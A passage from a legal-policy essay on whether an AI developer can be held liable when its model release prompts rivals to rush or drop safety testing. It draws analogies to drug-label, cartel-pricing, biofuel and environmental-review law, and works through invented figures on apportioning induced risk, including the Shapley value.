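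The first half of the paradox applies only partly to race acceleration. Rane argues that people predict one another better than they predict AI, because they share biology, culture and common experiences. B's directors face much the same pressures as A's, so A can guess what they might do after losing their largest customers by asking what it would do itself. Rane also describes foreseeability as requiring people to think through the results of their actions, "including the expected reactions of others", which is roughly what the plaintiff says A failed to do. The difficulty Rane describes is greatest in predicting what B's model would do without the tests.

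The second half applies in full, since A has no commercial reason to find out whether its launches make rivals less careful.

Rane proposes that regulators require developers to test their systems and disclose the results. Courts would presume that AI behaviour is less predictable than human behaviour. Developers could rebut presumptions against them by publishing a full analysis of how a model behaves, evidence from independent testers, and data that others can check. Regulators could adapt this proposal by requiring each developer to file a forecast of its rivals' responses before a major launch. If A filed nothing, a court could presume that A should have foreseen that B would rush.

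Evidence about how competitors would react would be worse than evidence about models, because an independent tester can run A's model thousands of times but can't repeatedly test how B's board would respond to a release. Publishing the forecasts could also cause antitrust trouble, because a document that predicts competitors' launch dates and A's own response to them looks a lot like an invitation to coordinate. Filing them confidentially with a regulator would avoid most of that problem. The regulator could compare the forecasts with what rivals did and, after a few years, would know which kinds of launch tend to lead to dropped tests.

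### Hindsight

Jurors who know that B's model poisoned a town will find it hard to judge how likely that seemed in March. Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski tested this effect in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante* (1995). They asked some participants whether a city should pay for a bridge operator during the winter to reduce the risk of a flood, and 24 percent said it should. They gave other participants the same information about the risk, but added that the city had not paid and that a flood had followed. Of these, 57 percent thought the city had been negligent. Telling participants to guard against hindsight made no significant difference.

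When a release speeds up a race, hindsight can distort the result in two ways. After the accident, B's model looks obviously dangerous, and B's decision to drop its tests looks inevitable. Jurors will also hear mostly about the famous episodes, so A's expert should reply with a complete list of launches. If A had launched twelve models before this one and B dropped tests after only one of them, the record suggests a roughly 8 percent chance that B would drop tests after any given launch. Twelve launches are too few for a precise estimate, but they give the jury a starting point other than the accident.

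A judge could also have jurors decide what A should have foreseen before they hear what happened at the water plant, though they would still know from the lawsuit that something had gone wrong. Abungu's categories might limit hindsight more, because a judge who asks whether a type of conduct creates a type of risk has less need to consider the accident.

The bias may instead lead jurors to underestimate the induced risk when the lawsuit concerns an accident with A's own model. They then have vivid evidence of A's own risk and perhaps none of harm through rivals. Some may put the induced risk at zero merely because no rival has had a disaster yet.

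### Firms that study their effect on rivals

Suppose A commissions a study of how B is likely to respond to A's launch, while another firm, D, prefers not to know. If both launch and B drops its tests each time, A looks more culpable than D because it was more conscientious. A plaintiff suing A can use the study to show that A was warned, while one suing D has only newspaper articles and executives' speeches.

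Negligence depends on what a reasonable firm would have known, so D can't avoid liability merely by choosing not to investigate. But a court may find that reasonable firms do not study their rivals' reactions, since hardly any are known to do it. Punitive damages also usually require proof that the defendant consciously ignored a danger, which would be much easier to show against A. Weil's N has a similar weakness because it depends on the defendant's information, and D would have less than A.

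The strength of the perverse incentive depends on what a court assumes about a firm that didn't investigate the risk. In an invented example, launching in March has a one-in-three chance of adding 0.3 percent of induced risk and a two-in-three chance of adding none. The average added risk is 0.1 percent, so if the harm would be $1 trillion, the expected harm is $1 billion. A study would reveal which case is true, and waiting until May would cost $400 million and remove the induced risk.

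If the court charges an uninformed firm for the average risk, D faces a charge of $1 billion. A does the study, waits only if the result is bad, and expects to lose about $133 million plus the cost of the study, so investigating is clearly better. But if the court decides that D could not have foreseen anything and charges it nothing, D is $133 million better off than A. Courts can therefore avoid most of the problem by charging a firm that did not investigate for the risk a sensible investigation would have led it to expect. They must also accept studies that find no risk, or A would bear the loss from a bad result without benefiting from a good one.

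A study should also count in A's favour if A acted on it. If A learned that B might drop its tests, and A then delayed its launch or warned a regulator, A has good evidence that it took reasonable care. If A launched anyway, a jury may fairly treat the study as evidence against A. In *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Company* (1981), a California appeals court upheld $3.5 million in punitive damages over a car whose fuel tank had failed in Ford's crash tests. Few people would conclude that Ford should have fared better if it had not run the tests.

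Legislatures could go further and keep such studies out of court. Federal law already protects some hospital reports about patient safety, so that staff will report mistakes without fear of a lawsuit. The federal rules of evidence also stop plaintiffs from using repairs made after an accident as proof of negligence. A similar rule for race studies would encourage firms to do them, but it would also hide some of the best evidence that a firm had deliberately provoked a rival. Protecting only studies that a firm gives to a regulator before launch would reduce that danger. A could not then claim protection for a forecast that it had kept to itself and used to time its launch for the day B was least able to respond safely.

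## Other areas of law that count, or refuse to count, competitors' responses

In several fields, one firm's actions regularly lead others to respond in ways that cause harm. A generic drug maker copies a competitor's warning label. A lift company outside a cartel raises its prices because the cartel raised its own. Farmers clear forest because distillers on another continent are buying more corn, and oil companies drill more wells because somebody built a railway. Courts and regulators have had to decide whether the first firm is responsible for the harm, and their reasons help predict how a court would treat A's release.

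### A competitor's generic drug

When a drug's patent expires, other companies may sell generic versions. Since 1984 Congress has let them skip most clinical trials if they show that their drug is equivalent to the original, but they must copy the original's label word for word. Only the brand-name maker may strengthen a warning without waiting for the regulator's approval. In *PLIVA v. Mensing* (2011), the United States Supreme Court held that patients cannot sue generic makers over warnings those makers had no power to change. Someone injured by a generic with a bad label can therefore sue over the label only if a court lets her sue the brand-name maker, even though it did not make or sell the drug that injured her.

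The California Court of Appeal was the first court to allow such a suit, in *Conte v. Wyeth, Inc.* (2008). Elizabeth Conte developed an incurable neurological disorder after taking generic metoclopramide for almost four years, though regulators had approved it for only 12 weeks. She had never taken Reglan, Wyeth's version of the drug. But pharmacists routinely fill prescriptions for Reglan with the generic, and her doctor had probably read Wyeth's description of the drug during his training. The court held that Wyeth should have expected doctors to rely on that description whichever version the patient received. Wyeth objected that it was unfair to make it pay for competitors who profited from its research. The court saw nothing unfair in making Wyeth bear its share of injuries that its own careless statements had helped cause.

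The Supreme Court of California agreed in *T.H. v. Novartis Pharmaceuticals Corporation* (2017). Twins alleged that a generic asthma drug, which their mother took to delay labour, had damaged their brains before birth, and that Novartis had failed to warn of the danger on the label of its brand-name version. The court reasoned that a brand-name maker knows "to a legal certainty" that generic labels will repeat any fault in its own. It added that the duty would cost nothing extra to meet, because federal law already required an accurate label, and would give brand-name makers a reason to keep their warnings up to date after losing most of their sales to generics. Neither California decision ordered anyone to pay; each settled only that the company owed a duty of care and that the case could continue.

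A is in a very different position from Novartis, which in effect wrote the warning labels on its competitors' drugs. B doesn't have to copy anything A writes, and the injured people can sue B. The California judges contrasted the drug cases with *O'Neil v. Crane* (2012), in which they had refused to hold valve and pump manufacturers responsible for asbestos in other companies' replacement parts. A resembles those manufacturers in that it ordinarily has no control over another company's product.

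A second holding in the *Novartis* case is more useful to a plaintiff. Novartis had sold its rights in the drug in 2001, six years before the twins' mother took it. The buyer, aaiPharma, could have strengthened the warning at any time but did not. The court held that this inaction was foreseeable and did not automatically end Novartis's responsibility. Nearly half of all prescriptions for the drug were for premature labour, so aaiPharma had the same commercial reason as Novartis not to strengthen the warning. The court thought that a company that had neglected its own duty had little basis for assuming its successor would do better.

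A plaintiff could say the same of A's under-tested release. If A dropped tests to meet a date, it could hardly be surprised that B did so under similar pressure. But unlike aaiPharma, which inherited a faulty label from Novartis, B inherited nothing from A. The holding also had narrow support. All seven judges accepted the duty to people who took the generic, but only four accepted a duty after the sale, and Horvitz & Levy's *4-3 drug liability opinion might be a rehearing candidate* (2017) points out that one of the four was a temporary judge chosen at random. The dissenters said that no court had ever recognised a duty after the sale. They accepted even the duty to people who took the generic only because federal law requires generic and brand-name labels to match.

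Most American courts refuse to follow California's decision in *Conte*. In *McNair v. Johnson & Johnson* (2018), Kimmy McNair had developed acute respiratory distress after taking a generic antibiotic made by Dr. Reddy's. She and her husband sued Janssen, which had developed the brand-name version and written the label. A majority of West Virginia's Supreme Court of Appeals accepted that foreseeability matters but held that it was not enough, because public policy also limits a firm's duties. The majority pointed out that Janssen earned nothing from the generic and so could not build the cost of these injuries into its price, and it left any remedy to Congress or the drug regulator. Two judges dissented, arguing that this was an ordinary case of a careless warning.

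The West Virginia judges borrowed an example from Iowa's highest court, which had once held a street racer responsible for his opponent's crash but refused to hold a brand-name drug maker responsible for a generic. In the example, the leading maker of car seats designs a popular seat, a competitor copies it, and a child is hurt in the copy. The Iowa court asked where liability would stop if the child could sue the leader. A would ask the same about its careful release. The car seat is a closer comparison to that release than the drug cases are, because no law obliges anyone to copy a car seat.

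By one federal appeals court's count, at least 55 decisions applying the law of 22 states had rejected claims like the McNairs', which is discouraging for anyone suing A. If most courts will not count a competitor's response when federal law dictates it word for word, they should be even less willing to count one that B's directors chose. That argument has a gap, because some of these courts reasoned that the injuries resulted from Congress's decision to require identical labels, which the brand-name maker did not control. A cannot blame Congress for B's haste, so that reason does not protect A. The point that the first firm earns nothing from the competitor's product still protects A fully.

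Massachusetts has taken a middle course. Its highest court allows patients who took a generic to sue the brand-name maker for a reckless failure to warn, according to Arnold & Porter's *West Virginia High Court Reaffirms Traditional Limits on Innovator Liability* (2018). Under a similar rule for AI, A would not be liable for the careful release or for most under-tested ones, but it could be liable for a provocative release if it knew that B could not respond safely.

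### Prices charged by firms outside a cartel

Suppose several lift makers secretly agree to charge 120 for a lift that would cost 100 in a competitive market. A company outside the agreement sees the higher price and raises its own from 100 to 115. Its customers pay 15 too much, although the company has broken no law and the cartel receives none of the extra money. Lawyers call this umbrella pricing, because the outsider shelters under the cartel's high price.

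The question reached the European Union's highest court, the Court of Justice, in *Kone AG and Others v ÖBB-Infrastruktur AG* (2014), a case about a lift cartel. Kone, Otis, Schindler and ThyssenKrupp had divided up the market in many countries, and in 2007 the European Commission fined several of the companies a total of €992 million. A subsidiary of Austria's state railway had bought lifts and escalators from companies outside the cartel. It claimed €1,839,239.74 from the cartel, the extra amount it said it had paid because the cartel had led those companies to charge more.

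Austrian law excluded the claim because its courts treated the outsider's price as an independent business decision, influenced by many things unrelated to the cartel, which broke the chain of causation. A would make almost exactly this argument about B. The European judges rejected it. They reasoned that even if the outsider's choice of price was "a purely autonomous decision", the outsider made it by reference to a market price that the cartel had distorted. A country could not exclude all such claims merely because an independent firm had set the price the buyer paid.

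The Court of Justice of the European Union set two conditions. In the circumstances of that market, the cartel must have been liable to make independent firms raise their prices, and its members must have been unable to ignore those circumstances. The Austrian courts had to decide whether the railway's claim met these conditions. The cartel's members also argued that they would be paying punitive damages, since they had gained nothing from the independent firms' sales. The court answered that compensation depends on what the victim lost and not on what the wrongdoer gained, which is the opposite of West Virginia's reasoning about drug makers.

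A plaintiff could argue that A's release meets the same two conditions. In a market where a few developers are months apart and watch one another daily, a launch is liable to make the others hurry, and A could not have failed to notice that. But the European judges relied heavily on the purpose of the law the cartel had broken. That law protects prices set by free competition, and cartels are illegal because they distort prices, including those that outsiders charge. A's careful release breaks no law, and competition law is supposed to encourage firms to make their rivals work harder. The case would help a plaintiff only if some other rule already made A's release wrongful because of its effect on rivals.

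American appeals courts disagree about umbrella claims, and the Supreme Court has not settled the question. In 1979 the US Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit rejected such a claim in *Mid-West Paper Products v. Continental Group*, which concerned an alleged conspiracy to fix the price of paper and plastic bags. The court thought the link between the conspiracy and an outsider's prices was too tenuous and the damages too speculative. American antitrust plaintiffs recover three times their loss, so the conspirators would also have paid triple for overcharges that other sellers collected. WilmerHale's *European Court of Justice Provides Guidance Regarding Potential Liability of Cartel Members* quotes a federal trial judge who took the same view in 1999, calling the measurement of umbrella damages "a highly speculative endeavor".

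The decision that lawyers usually cite on the other side helps plaintiffs less than it appears to. Cattle feeders, who fatten animals for slaughter, accused supermarket chains of conspiring to hold down the price of beef. The feeders had sold their cattle to meat packers, not to the chains. In 1979 the US Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit revived their claim after a trial judge had dismissed it. The feeders then lost before trial because they could not show that packers passed the supermarkets' prices back to them by something like a fixed formula. The appeals court affirmed that loss in a second decision, also called *Beef Industry Antitrust Litigation*. In 2003 the Seventh Circuit supported umbrella claims more clearly, observing that a cartel raises prices across the whole market and so injures the customers of firms outside the cartel in the same way as its own.

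The feeders' failure is a bad sign for anyone suing A. A packer's offer for cattle follows the price of beef fairly regularly, and there are thousands of sales from which to estimate the relationship. B's board follows no formula when it decides whether to drop a test, and it makes that decision only a few times a year. A court that found beef prices too loosely connected would find the link from A's launch to B's tests much looser. The concern about triple damages also applies to Weil's proposal. Adding induced risk to N would make A pay, on top of compensation, for danger created by competitors' products that earned A nothing, and a judge who disliked umbrella claims for that reason would probably dislike this too.

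### Land cleared because of biofuel

Fuel suppliers in California pay for what strangers do in response to a change in the market, without anyone being accused of wrongdoing. Under the state's Low Carbon Fuel Standard, each fuel receives a score for the greenhouse gases released over its whole life, in grams of carbon dioxide per megajoule of energy. A supplier whose fuel scores above the yearly limit has to buy credits from suppliers of cleaner fuel. The score for corn ethanol covers growing the corn, distilling it and transporting the fuel, plus an amount for indirect land-use change. When distillers buy corn, its price rises, and somewhere in the world a farmer ploughs up forest or grassland to grow the food that the ethanol displaced. The score includes this effect even though no one can trace a particular farmer's decision to a particular distiller.

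The state's Air Resources Board gets its figure from a model of world trade developed at Purdue University. Analysts first run the model as the economy stood, then add several billion gallons of ethanol a year and let prices adjust. Part of the extra corn comes from higher yields on existing farms, part from people and livestock consuming less, and the rest from newly cleared land. A second model estimates how much carbon each hectare releases, depending on where it is and what grew there. The analysts then spread that carbon over 30 years of fuel:

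charge = (hectares cleared × carbon released per hectare) / (energy in a year's extra fuel × 30)

The numbers in this example are invented but realistic. Ten billion extra gallons of ethanol a year contain about 810 billion megajoules. If producing that ethanol leads farmers to clear 2 million hectares, and each hectare releases 250 tonnes of carbon dioxide, the total is 500 million tonnes. That is about 21 grams per megajoule if spread over 30 years, or about 31 if spread over 20. The period is a convention, but choosing 20 years instead of 30 raises the charge by half.

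In its 2009 rule the Board set the charge for corn ethanol at 30 grams. In 2015 it cut the charge by about a third, to 19.8 grams. The cut came from changes in how the Board estimated the charge, each of them defensible. The Board updated its trade data, changed its assumptions about how farmers use pasture and how yields respond to prices, replaced its estimates of the carbon in different kinds of land, and averaged 30 runs of the model with different settings.

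The difference was large enough to change whether ethanol scored better or worse than gasoline. Under the 2009 rule, average Midwestern ethanol scored 69.4 grams before the land charge and 99.4 after it, which was worse than California's gasoline at about 95.9. With a land charge of 19.8 grams and nothing else changed, it would have scored 89.2, better than gasoline. Independent estimates varied even more. Timothy Searchinger and colleagues put the land-use effect at about 104 grams in 2008, and Richard Plevin and colleagues calculated in 2010 that it could plausibly lie between 21 and 142.

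The charge survives this uncertainty partly because every supplier of corn ethanol bears the same charge per megajoule, so no one has to prove that a particular sale caused a particular field to be cleared. The Board also publishes its assumptions, and anyone can dispute them. In *POET v. California Air Resources Board* (2013), a state appeals court found that the Board had improperly kept some of its consultants' emails about land-use modelling out of the public file, but it left the rule in force while the Board corrected its procedure. The Board can also lower the charge when the model improves, as it did in 2015.

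A jury's award has none of these features. In the drug-trial example, an induced risk of 0.1 percent adds $1 billion to N. Suppose a better model, published six years after the verdict, cut that estimate by a third, as California's did. A would have overpaid by more than $300 million and would be unlikely to recover it. An expert who gives a court a figure from a model of the AI race should therefore show how the figure changes under other reasonable assumptions, and say which assumption affects it most.

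Race models are also less well supported than the trade model. More demand for corn reliably raises its price, so the Board's analysts disagreed about the size of the effect but seldom about its direction. In Gan's model of racing labs, the direction of the rivals' response depends on the number of labs and the size of the prize. The Board could also check its assumptions against decades of harvests, prices and satellite images, while no comparable data exist for frontier AI.

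Legislators can authorise or forbid this kind of charge. California's Board acted under a 2006 climate law that gave it broad powers without mentioning indirect land use. In 2007 Congress explicitly told the federal environmental regulator to count significant emissions from land-use change when scoring renewable fuels. But in 2025 it ordered the Treasury to leave indirect land-use change out of its calculations for a clean-fuel tax credit. Whether a supplier is held responsible for what distant farmers do has depended on which law applied to the fuel, even though the farmers' behaviour did not change.

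### Other people's projects in environmental review

A group of Utah counties wanted an 88-mile railway to connect the oil fields of the Uinta Basin to the national network. Federal law requires an agency to study the environmental effects of a major project before approving it, and the Surface Transportation Board produced a study of more than 3,600 pages. Eagle County in Colorado and several environmental groups objected that the Board had written too little about the extra drilling the railway would encourage in Utah and the extra refining on the Gulf Coast. A federal appeals court agreed with them.

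The Supreme Court reversed that decision without dissent in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025). Justice Kavanaugh, writing for five of the eight justices who took part, held that the agency could confine its study to the railway. Drilling and refining were separate projects that other people would decide on and the agency did not regulate. An agency need not study the effects of such projects even if it can foresee them, and judges should defer to its choice of how far the study should extend. Justice Sotomayor and two colleagues agreed with the result on a narrower ground. They reasoned that the agency had no power to reject a railway because of what its customers might do with the oil, so studying that harm could not have affected its decision.

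A's lawyers would quote this case early because it is a recent decision of the country's highest court, it deals with a response that everyone expected, and the majority thought a separate project could break the chain of causation, much as a superseding cause does in tort. Distance matters little. If the railway itself polluted a river, the agency might have to consider the effects many miles downstream, but it could stop where somebody else's decision began.

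The case is weaker authority than it looks because nobody was seeking compensation. The law at issue requires agencies to study harm, but does not require anyone to avoid it or pay for it. The majority was worried about studies that take years and lawsuits that delay construction even longer. It also left agencies free to include other people's projects in their studies, so it did not hold that the drilling was unrelated to the railway. A judge in a tort case has no agency to defer to and, unlike the railway's regulator, can hold both firms liable.

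Justice Sotomayor's reasoning suggests a better test for A than the majority's. She asked whether the agency could have acted on the information. A could have, because no law required it to launch in March. But if A could have delayed only by agreeing on dates with B, antitrust law would have been an obstacle, and A's position would be closer to the agency's.

The decision would matter more directly if Congress required a federal licence to release a frontier model. The licensing agency might then argue by analogy that it need not consider how competitors would respond. Legislators who want the agency to consider whether a release would speed up competitors should write that into the statute.

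### What decides whether a response counts

| Field | How free was the response? | Who sets the amount? | Legal basis | Does the response count? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generic drug labels | Federal law dictated it | A jury | Judge-made negligence law | Yes in California, and in Massachusetts if the brand-name maker was reckless; no in most other courts |
| Prices outside a cartel | Free, but guided by the market price | A court, with economists' help | European treaty; American antitrust statutes | Yes in Europe, on two conditions; American courts disagree |
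| Land cleared for crops | Free, but averaged over many farmers | A regulator, using a published model | Climate and fuel statutes | Yes in California; it varies under federal law |
| Projects a railway encourages | Free, and subject to other approvals | Nobody, since no one pays | Statute requiring a study | The agency may leave it out |

The table shows that whether a response is automatic or free does not settle whether the law counts it. Most courts refuse to charge the brand-name maker even though generic makers have no choice about their labels. California, however, charges for what farmers do, and farmers are entirely free. Freedom matters mainly to the quality of the evidence. A label that must match is certain to match, and thousands of farmers are fairly predictable on average, but B's board is harder to predict because it is a handful of people making an unusual decision.

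Statutes and treaties explain more of the pattern. The first firm is held responsible for others' independent responses where a legislature or treaty has made the market effect itself a reason for the law, as with cartels in Europe and biofuels in California. When judges would have to create the liability themselves, as with generic drugs, most decline and suggest that the legislature act. No American statute requires courts to count the risk that a release adds through competitors, so a suit against A would be less promising because it would depend on judges creating the liability.

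Of the four, umbrella pricing most resembles a release that speeds up rivals. In both cases, one firm changes the market and an independent competitor responds in the way that now suits it best. The competitor copies no text and is not legally compelled to respond, and the first firm earns nothing from the competitor's sales. The resemblance is strongest when B only works faster, because B has then done nothing wrong, like the lift company that raised its price. When B drops tests, it is more like aaiPharma, since both failed in a duty of their own for the same commercial reasons as the firm before them.

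The comparison helps the plaintiff less than this might suggest. The lift makers had already broken the law, and their conduct was illegal because of its effect on the market. Even then, American courts disagree about whether customers of firms that took no part can recover. Only the provocative version of A's release involves a comparable fault, and only if A's files show that it was trying to force an unsafe response. For the careful release, the car seat is the closer comparison, and most American judges would give the same answer as the Iowa court.

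Early arrival is different again, because no plaintiff can trace the lost months to one launch, just as nobody can trace a cleared field to one distillery. California handled this by charging every supplier an average amount, which the state could revise. A legislature could charge AI developers for early arrival in the same way, but a jury deciding a lawsuit against one firm could not.

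## Dividing the risk among the firms and putting it into a damages award

Suppose A's release was wrongful and made B and C hurry, A should have expected that response, and B's and C's own choices do not excuse A. A court would still have to decide how much of the added risk to charge to A. B is also responsible for its own haste. If B pays for all the risk created by its hurrying, and A pays for the part that A prompted, the two firms together pay for that part twice.

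In an invented example, a catastrophe too large to insure would cost $10 trillion. A's own model and research add a 10-in-a-million chance of it, so A's own risk is an expected loss of $100 million. B and C each bring their work forward by two months, and each month gained by either firm adds another 2 in a million. The total added by both firms is 8 in a million, or $80 million. An expert who has read the rivals' schedules attributes a quarter of the speed-up to A's release and the rest to new chips, impatient customers and other competitors. The induced risk is therefore $20 million, half of it through B and half through C.

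### Three ways to charge for the same risk

A court could leave induced risk out of A's bill, charge it in full to both A and the rival, or split it between them. B's haste and C's haste are worth $40 million each, and A prompted $10 million of each. If all three firms acted wrongfully and can pay, their bills in millions of dollars are:

| Rule | A | B | C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave induced risk out of A's bill | 100 | 40 | 40 | 180 |
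| Charge it in full to both | 120 | 40 | 40 | 200 |
| Split it equally between A and each rival | 110 | 35 | 35 | 180 |

The expected harm is $180 million, so charging each firm in full collects $20 million too much. Splitting the charge among the firms corrects the total, but B then pays $5 million less than the expected harm its hurrying creates. Splitting also gives B a reason to write in its files that A forced it to hurry.

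Double counting happens only if the rival, B, pays, so there is none if B is bankrupt or beyond the reach of American courts. Under Weil's proposal, B would pay only after its own model had caused some smaller injury, so it might never pay if its model's dangers give little warning.

The trials would also be separate. A court hearing the case against A does not know what another court will later charge B, and B's court does not have to follow the first court's split. Equal sharing gives the right total only if both courts use it.

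Joint and several liability is a standard legal tool for collecting from several wrongdoers when one of them cannot pay. *Economic Analysis of Joint and Several Liability* explains that each defendant is liable for the entire harm, though the plaintiff cannot recover more than the total. The rule does not help much here because, as Weil points out in online comments on his proposal, pooling the defendants' assets raises the largest harm a court can compensate by less than a factor of ten.

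### Making each firm face all the harm it could have prevented

Economists have a good argument for charging both firms in full. *Tortfest* (Dillbary 2013) gives the usual example. Any one of four bystanders could prevent an expected harm of $100 by spending $60. Someone should spend the money, but if the law splits the damages four ways, each bystander expects to pay only $25 and does nothing.

The same thing can happen to A. Suppose that waiting until May would cost A $15 million and remove the whole $20 million of induced risk. Under the full charge, A saves $20 million by waiting, so it waits. Under equal sharing, it saves only $10 million, so it launches in March. If the court leaves induced risk out, A has no financial reason to consider it.

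Full charging also fits Weil's statement in *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* that developers should expect to pay roughly the amount of harm they expect to cause. The $20 million of risk would not exist without both A's release and B's and C's decisions, so all three firms cause it. Each firm therefore pays only for risk it caused, even though the payments add up to more than the total risk.

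That excess can make firms abandon worthwhile projects. Suppose the three firms' projects are worth $190 million in total after ordinary costs, and the danger costs $180 million. The projects are worth doing, but the firms would abandon them if they had to pay $200 million. The excess would also give victims more than the harm is worth. A legislature could send it to the state instead, as Oregon already does with part of each punitive award.

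Cooter and Porat's *Total Liability for Excessive Harm* (2007) proposes a more ambitious version for cases in which the authorities can measure the total harm but not each firm's contribution. Each firm pays for all of the harm above the level that would remain if every firm took proper care. If they all do, nobody pays anything. The scheme needs a reliable measurement of the total. A regulator can get one for smoke or dirty water from polluters, which are Cooter and Porat's example, but nobody can measure the AI industry's total chance of causing a catastrophe, or say what it would be if every developer took proper care.

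In Gan's model, three labs race and each counts only a third of the danger it adds. If each counted all of it, Gan finds that the probability of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 33 percent, compared with 6 percent under a common rule. Making the labs count their own hazard therefore achieves 42 of the possible 69 percentage points of reduction, without charging them for their effect on rivals. The other 27 points come from the contest for the commercial prize, which would continue. A charge that included harm to the public, which the model leaves out, should slow the labs further. But the result suggests that a court can achieve most of what liability can do by correctly charging each lab for its own hazard.

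### The Shapley value

The Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953, provides a mathematical argument for equal sharing. It divides a joint result among the parties that produced it. Each party's share is the amount the result changes when that party is added, averaged over every possible order of adding the parties.

With A, B and C there are six orders. In two of them A comes first and adds only its own $100 million. In two, A comes second, after one rival. It then adds $110 million, because its release also prompts $10 million of that rival's haste. In the last two A comes third and adds $120 million. The average is $110 million. The general formula gives the same answer without listing the orders:

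A's share = Σ [(s − 1)! × (n − s)! / n!] × [v(S) − v(S without A)]

The sum runs over every group S that includes A. The number of firms is n, the number of firms in S is s, and v(S) is the risk S would have created if the other firms had behaved properly.

Dehez and Ferey (2013), in *How to share joint liability*, applied the Shapley value to people who have jointly caused damage. Ferey and Dehez (2016), in *Multiple Causation, Apportionment, and the Shapley Value*, compared it with American tort law. They concentrate on successive injuries, as when one driver knocks a man down and a second driver makes his injuries worse. If the first driver causes damage d₁ and the second adds d₂, the first pays d₁ plus half of d₂, and the second pays the other half of d₂. If a third driver adds d₃, each of the three drivers pays a third of d₃.

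This matters when A influences one firm through another. Suppose C hurried because B had hurried, and B had hurried because of A. The three firms then divide C's $10 million of induced risk equally, and A owes about $108.3 million instead of $110 million. The further down the chain a firm is, the smaller A's share of that firm's induced risk.

Ferey and Dehez also set a floor and a ceiling on what each wrongdoer should pay. The floor is the damage it would have caused alone, and the ceiling is the damage its participation added. A's floor is $100 million, which is what it pays if the court leaves induced risk out. Its ceiling is $120 million, which is what it pays if the court charges induced risk in full. Either amount is defensible for A alone, but charging in full puts all the firms at their ceilings at once.

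A judge can choose a point between the floor and the ceiling by giving the wrongdoers different weights. In *Webb v Barclays Bank* (2001), which Ferey and Dehez use as their main example, a bank employee with a leg weakened by polio tripped on the bank's badly kept forecourt. A hospital then negligently advised her to have the leg amputated. England's Court of Appeal made the bank pay for all of the first injury, £53,945, and a quarter of the £112,008 that the amputation added. The hospital paid the other three quarters because the court thought it much more to blame. With the same weights, A would pay $105 million. If A had chosen its launch date to force an unsafe response, a court might reverse the weights and charge it $115 million.

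The American Restatement uses a similar method. The jury first divides the damage by cause, then assigns percentages of responsibility for each part it cannot divide further. A plaintiff who proposed equal or weighted sharing would therefore be building on an existing approach. *Relative Responsibility for Cartel Damages* recommends the Shapley value for dividing damages among cartel members, who, like the AI firms, are competitors whose separate contributions are hard to see.

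Averaging matters because an expert could otherwise choose the order that gives a much higher or lower share. Gan calculates how much of the gap between racing and a common rule comes from the contest for the prize. The contest accounts for 91 percent of the gap if he removes it first, but 39 percent if he first makes each lab count all its own hazard. The average is 65 percent, and it falls to 44 percent when he lowers the overall danger from 75 to 25 percent.

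When either of two releases would have been enough to make B hurry, both releasing firms can escape liability under the ordinary test of factual cause. *Causation and the Incentives of Multiple Injurers* examines this counterintuitive result, among others. Suppose A and another firm, D, launched in the same week, and either launch alone would have made B hurry enough to add $10 million of risk. Neither launch added to the effect of the other, so each firm's ceiling for this part is zero. Under the Shapley value, A and D would still bear about $1.7 million each, and B would bear the remaining $6.7 million. A court that wanted to hold A and D liable could use those shares as a principled basis for damages.

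Ferey and Dehez developed their model for damage that has already happened, whereas the $180 million here is a risk. Applying the model to a risk is still reasonable, because they suggest using expected damage where nobody can observe what would have happened otherwise, as in asbestos cases. More seriously, the method divides damage among wrongdoers but cannot identify them. If A's release was careful and lawful, A has no share to calculate. If B merely worked faster and broke no duty, A would be the only wrongdoer and would bear the whole $10 million that it prompted through B, which is more than it would pay if B had also broken a duty.

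### How much depends on the traced share

The expert's least certain number is probably the quarter of the speed-up traced to A. It enters the award like this:

A's bill = $100 million + (traced share × $80 million × A's part)

A's part is 0 if the court leaves induced risk out, 1 if it charges A in full and one half if it shares the risk equally. In millions of dollars:

| Speed-up traced to A | Induced risk | Left out | Charged in full | Shared equally |
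|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| One eighth | 10 | 100 | 110 | 105 |
| One quarter | 20 | 100 | 120 | 110 |
| Three eighths | 30 | 100 | 130 | 115 |
| One half | 40 | 100 | 140 | 120 |

Sharing has the practical advantage of halving the effect of any mistake in the traced share, but mistakes about own risk still matter more here. If A's own risk were 5 or 20 chances in a million instead of 10, its bill before any induced risk would be $50 million or $200 million instead of $100 million. Months of legal argument about rivals' schedules could change the award by less than a modest change in the estimate for A's own model.

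The opposite is true for a very safe firm. If A's own risk were 1 in a million, it would owe $10 million, $30 million or $20 million under the three rules, so the choice of rule could triple what it owes.

### Charging whoever releases first

The figures in the example are too small to change when anyone launches. In Gan's baseline, each month of lead multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by about 1.08. If three labs are level and one gains a month's lead, its chance of winning the prize rises from 33.3 percent to 35 percent. If the prize were worth $100 billion, that month would be worth about $1.7 billion, so A would willingly pay $20 million for it.

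If the dangers were a hundred times greater, the charge for induced risk would be $2 billion, large enough that each firm would prefer to launch second. The plaintiff wants some delay, but the firm that eventually launches first may be the one that expects never to pay, because it is nearly insolvent or because no American court can reach its assets. A safety-conscious developer with a better model would wait for that firm to launch first.

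Firms could also avoid releasing first without slowing down. A might keep its best model for internal research, as Anthropic said it was doing with Model 2, or release the model's abilities in small steps so that no single launch looked important. B could hurry for months and launch the day after A. A charge based on how much each release sped up rivals would be harder to avoid than one based on release order, and it would not apply to a first release that nobody followed, but it would require much more evidence.

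Even a charge that worked perfectly on the first firm would have a limited effect. If only one of Gan's three labs cuts its research to the level of the common rule, the industry's risk falls by just 27 percent of the amount it would fall if the rule bound all three.

### Limits on punitive damages

All these sums would be awarded as punitive damages, which the Constitution restricts. The leading case on their size is the U.S. Supreme Court's *State Farm Mutual Automobile Insurance Co. v. Campbell* (2003). Curtis Campbell had caused a fatal road accident. His insurer refused to settle for the $50,000 limit of his policy and told him his assets were safe, but the trial ended in a judgment of $185,849 against him. The insurer then suggested that he sell his house, though it eventually paid the full amount. Utah's highest court upheld $145 million in punitive damages against the insurer, on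 top of $1 million in compensation.

The U.S. Supreme Court found the award excessive. It declined to set a fixed limit but said few awards of ten times the compensation or more would satisfy due process. When the compensation is already substantial, the limit may be an amount equal to it. Courts may award more when a particularly egregious act has caused only a small economic loss.

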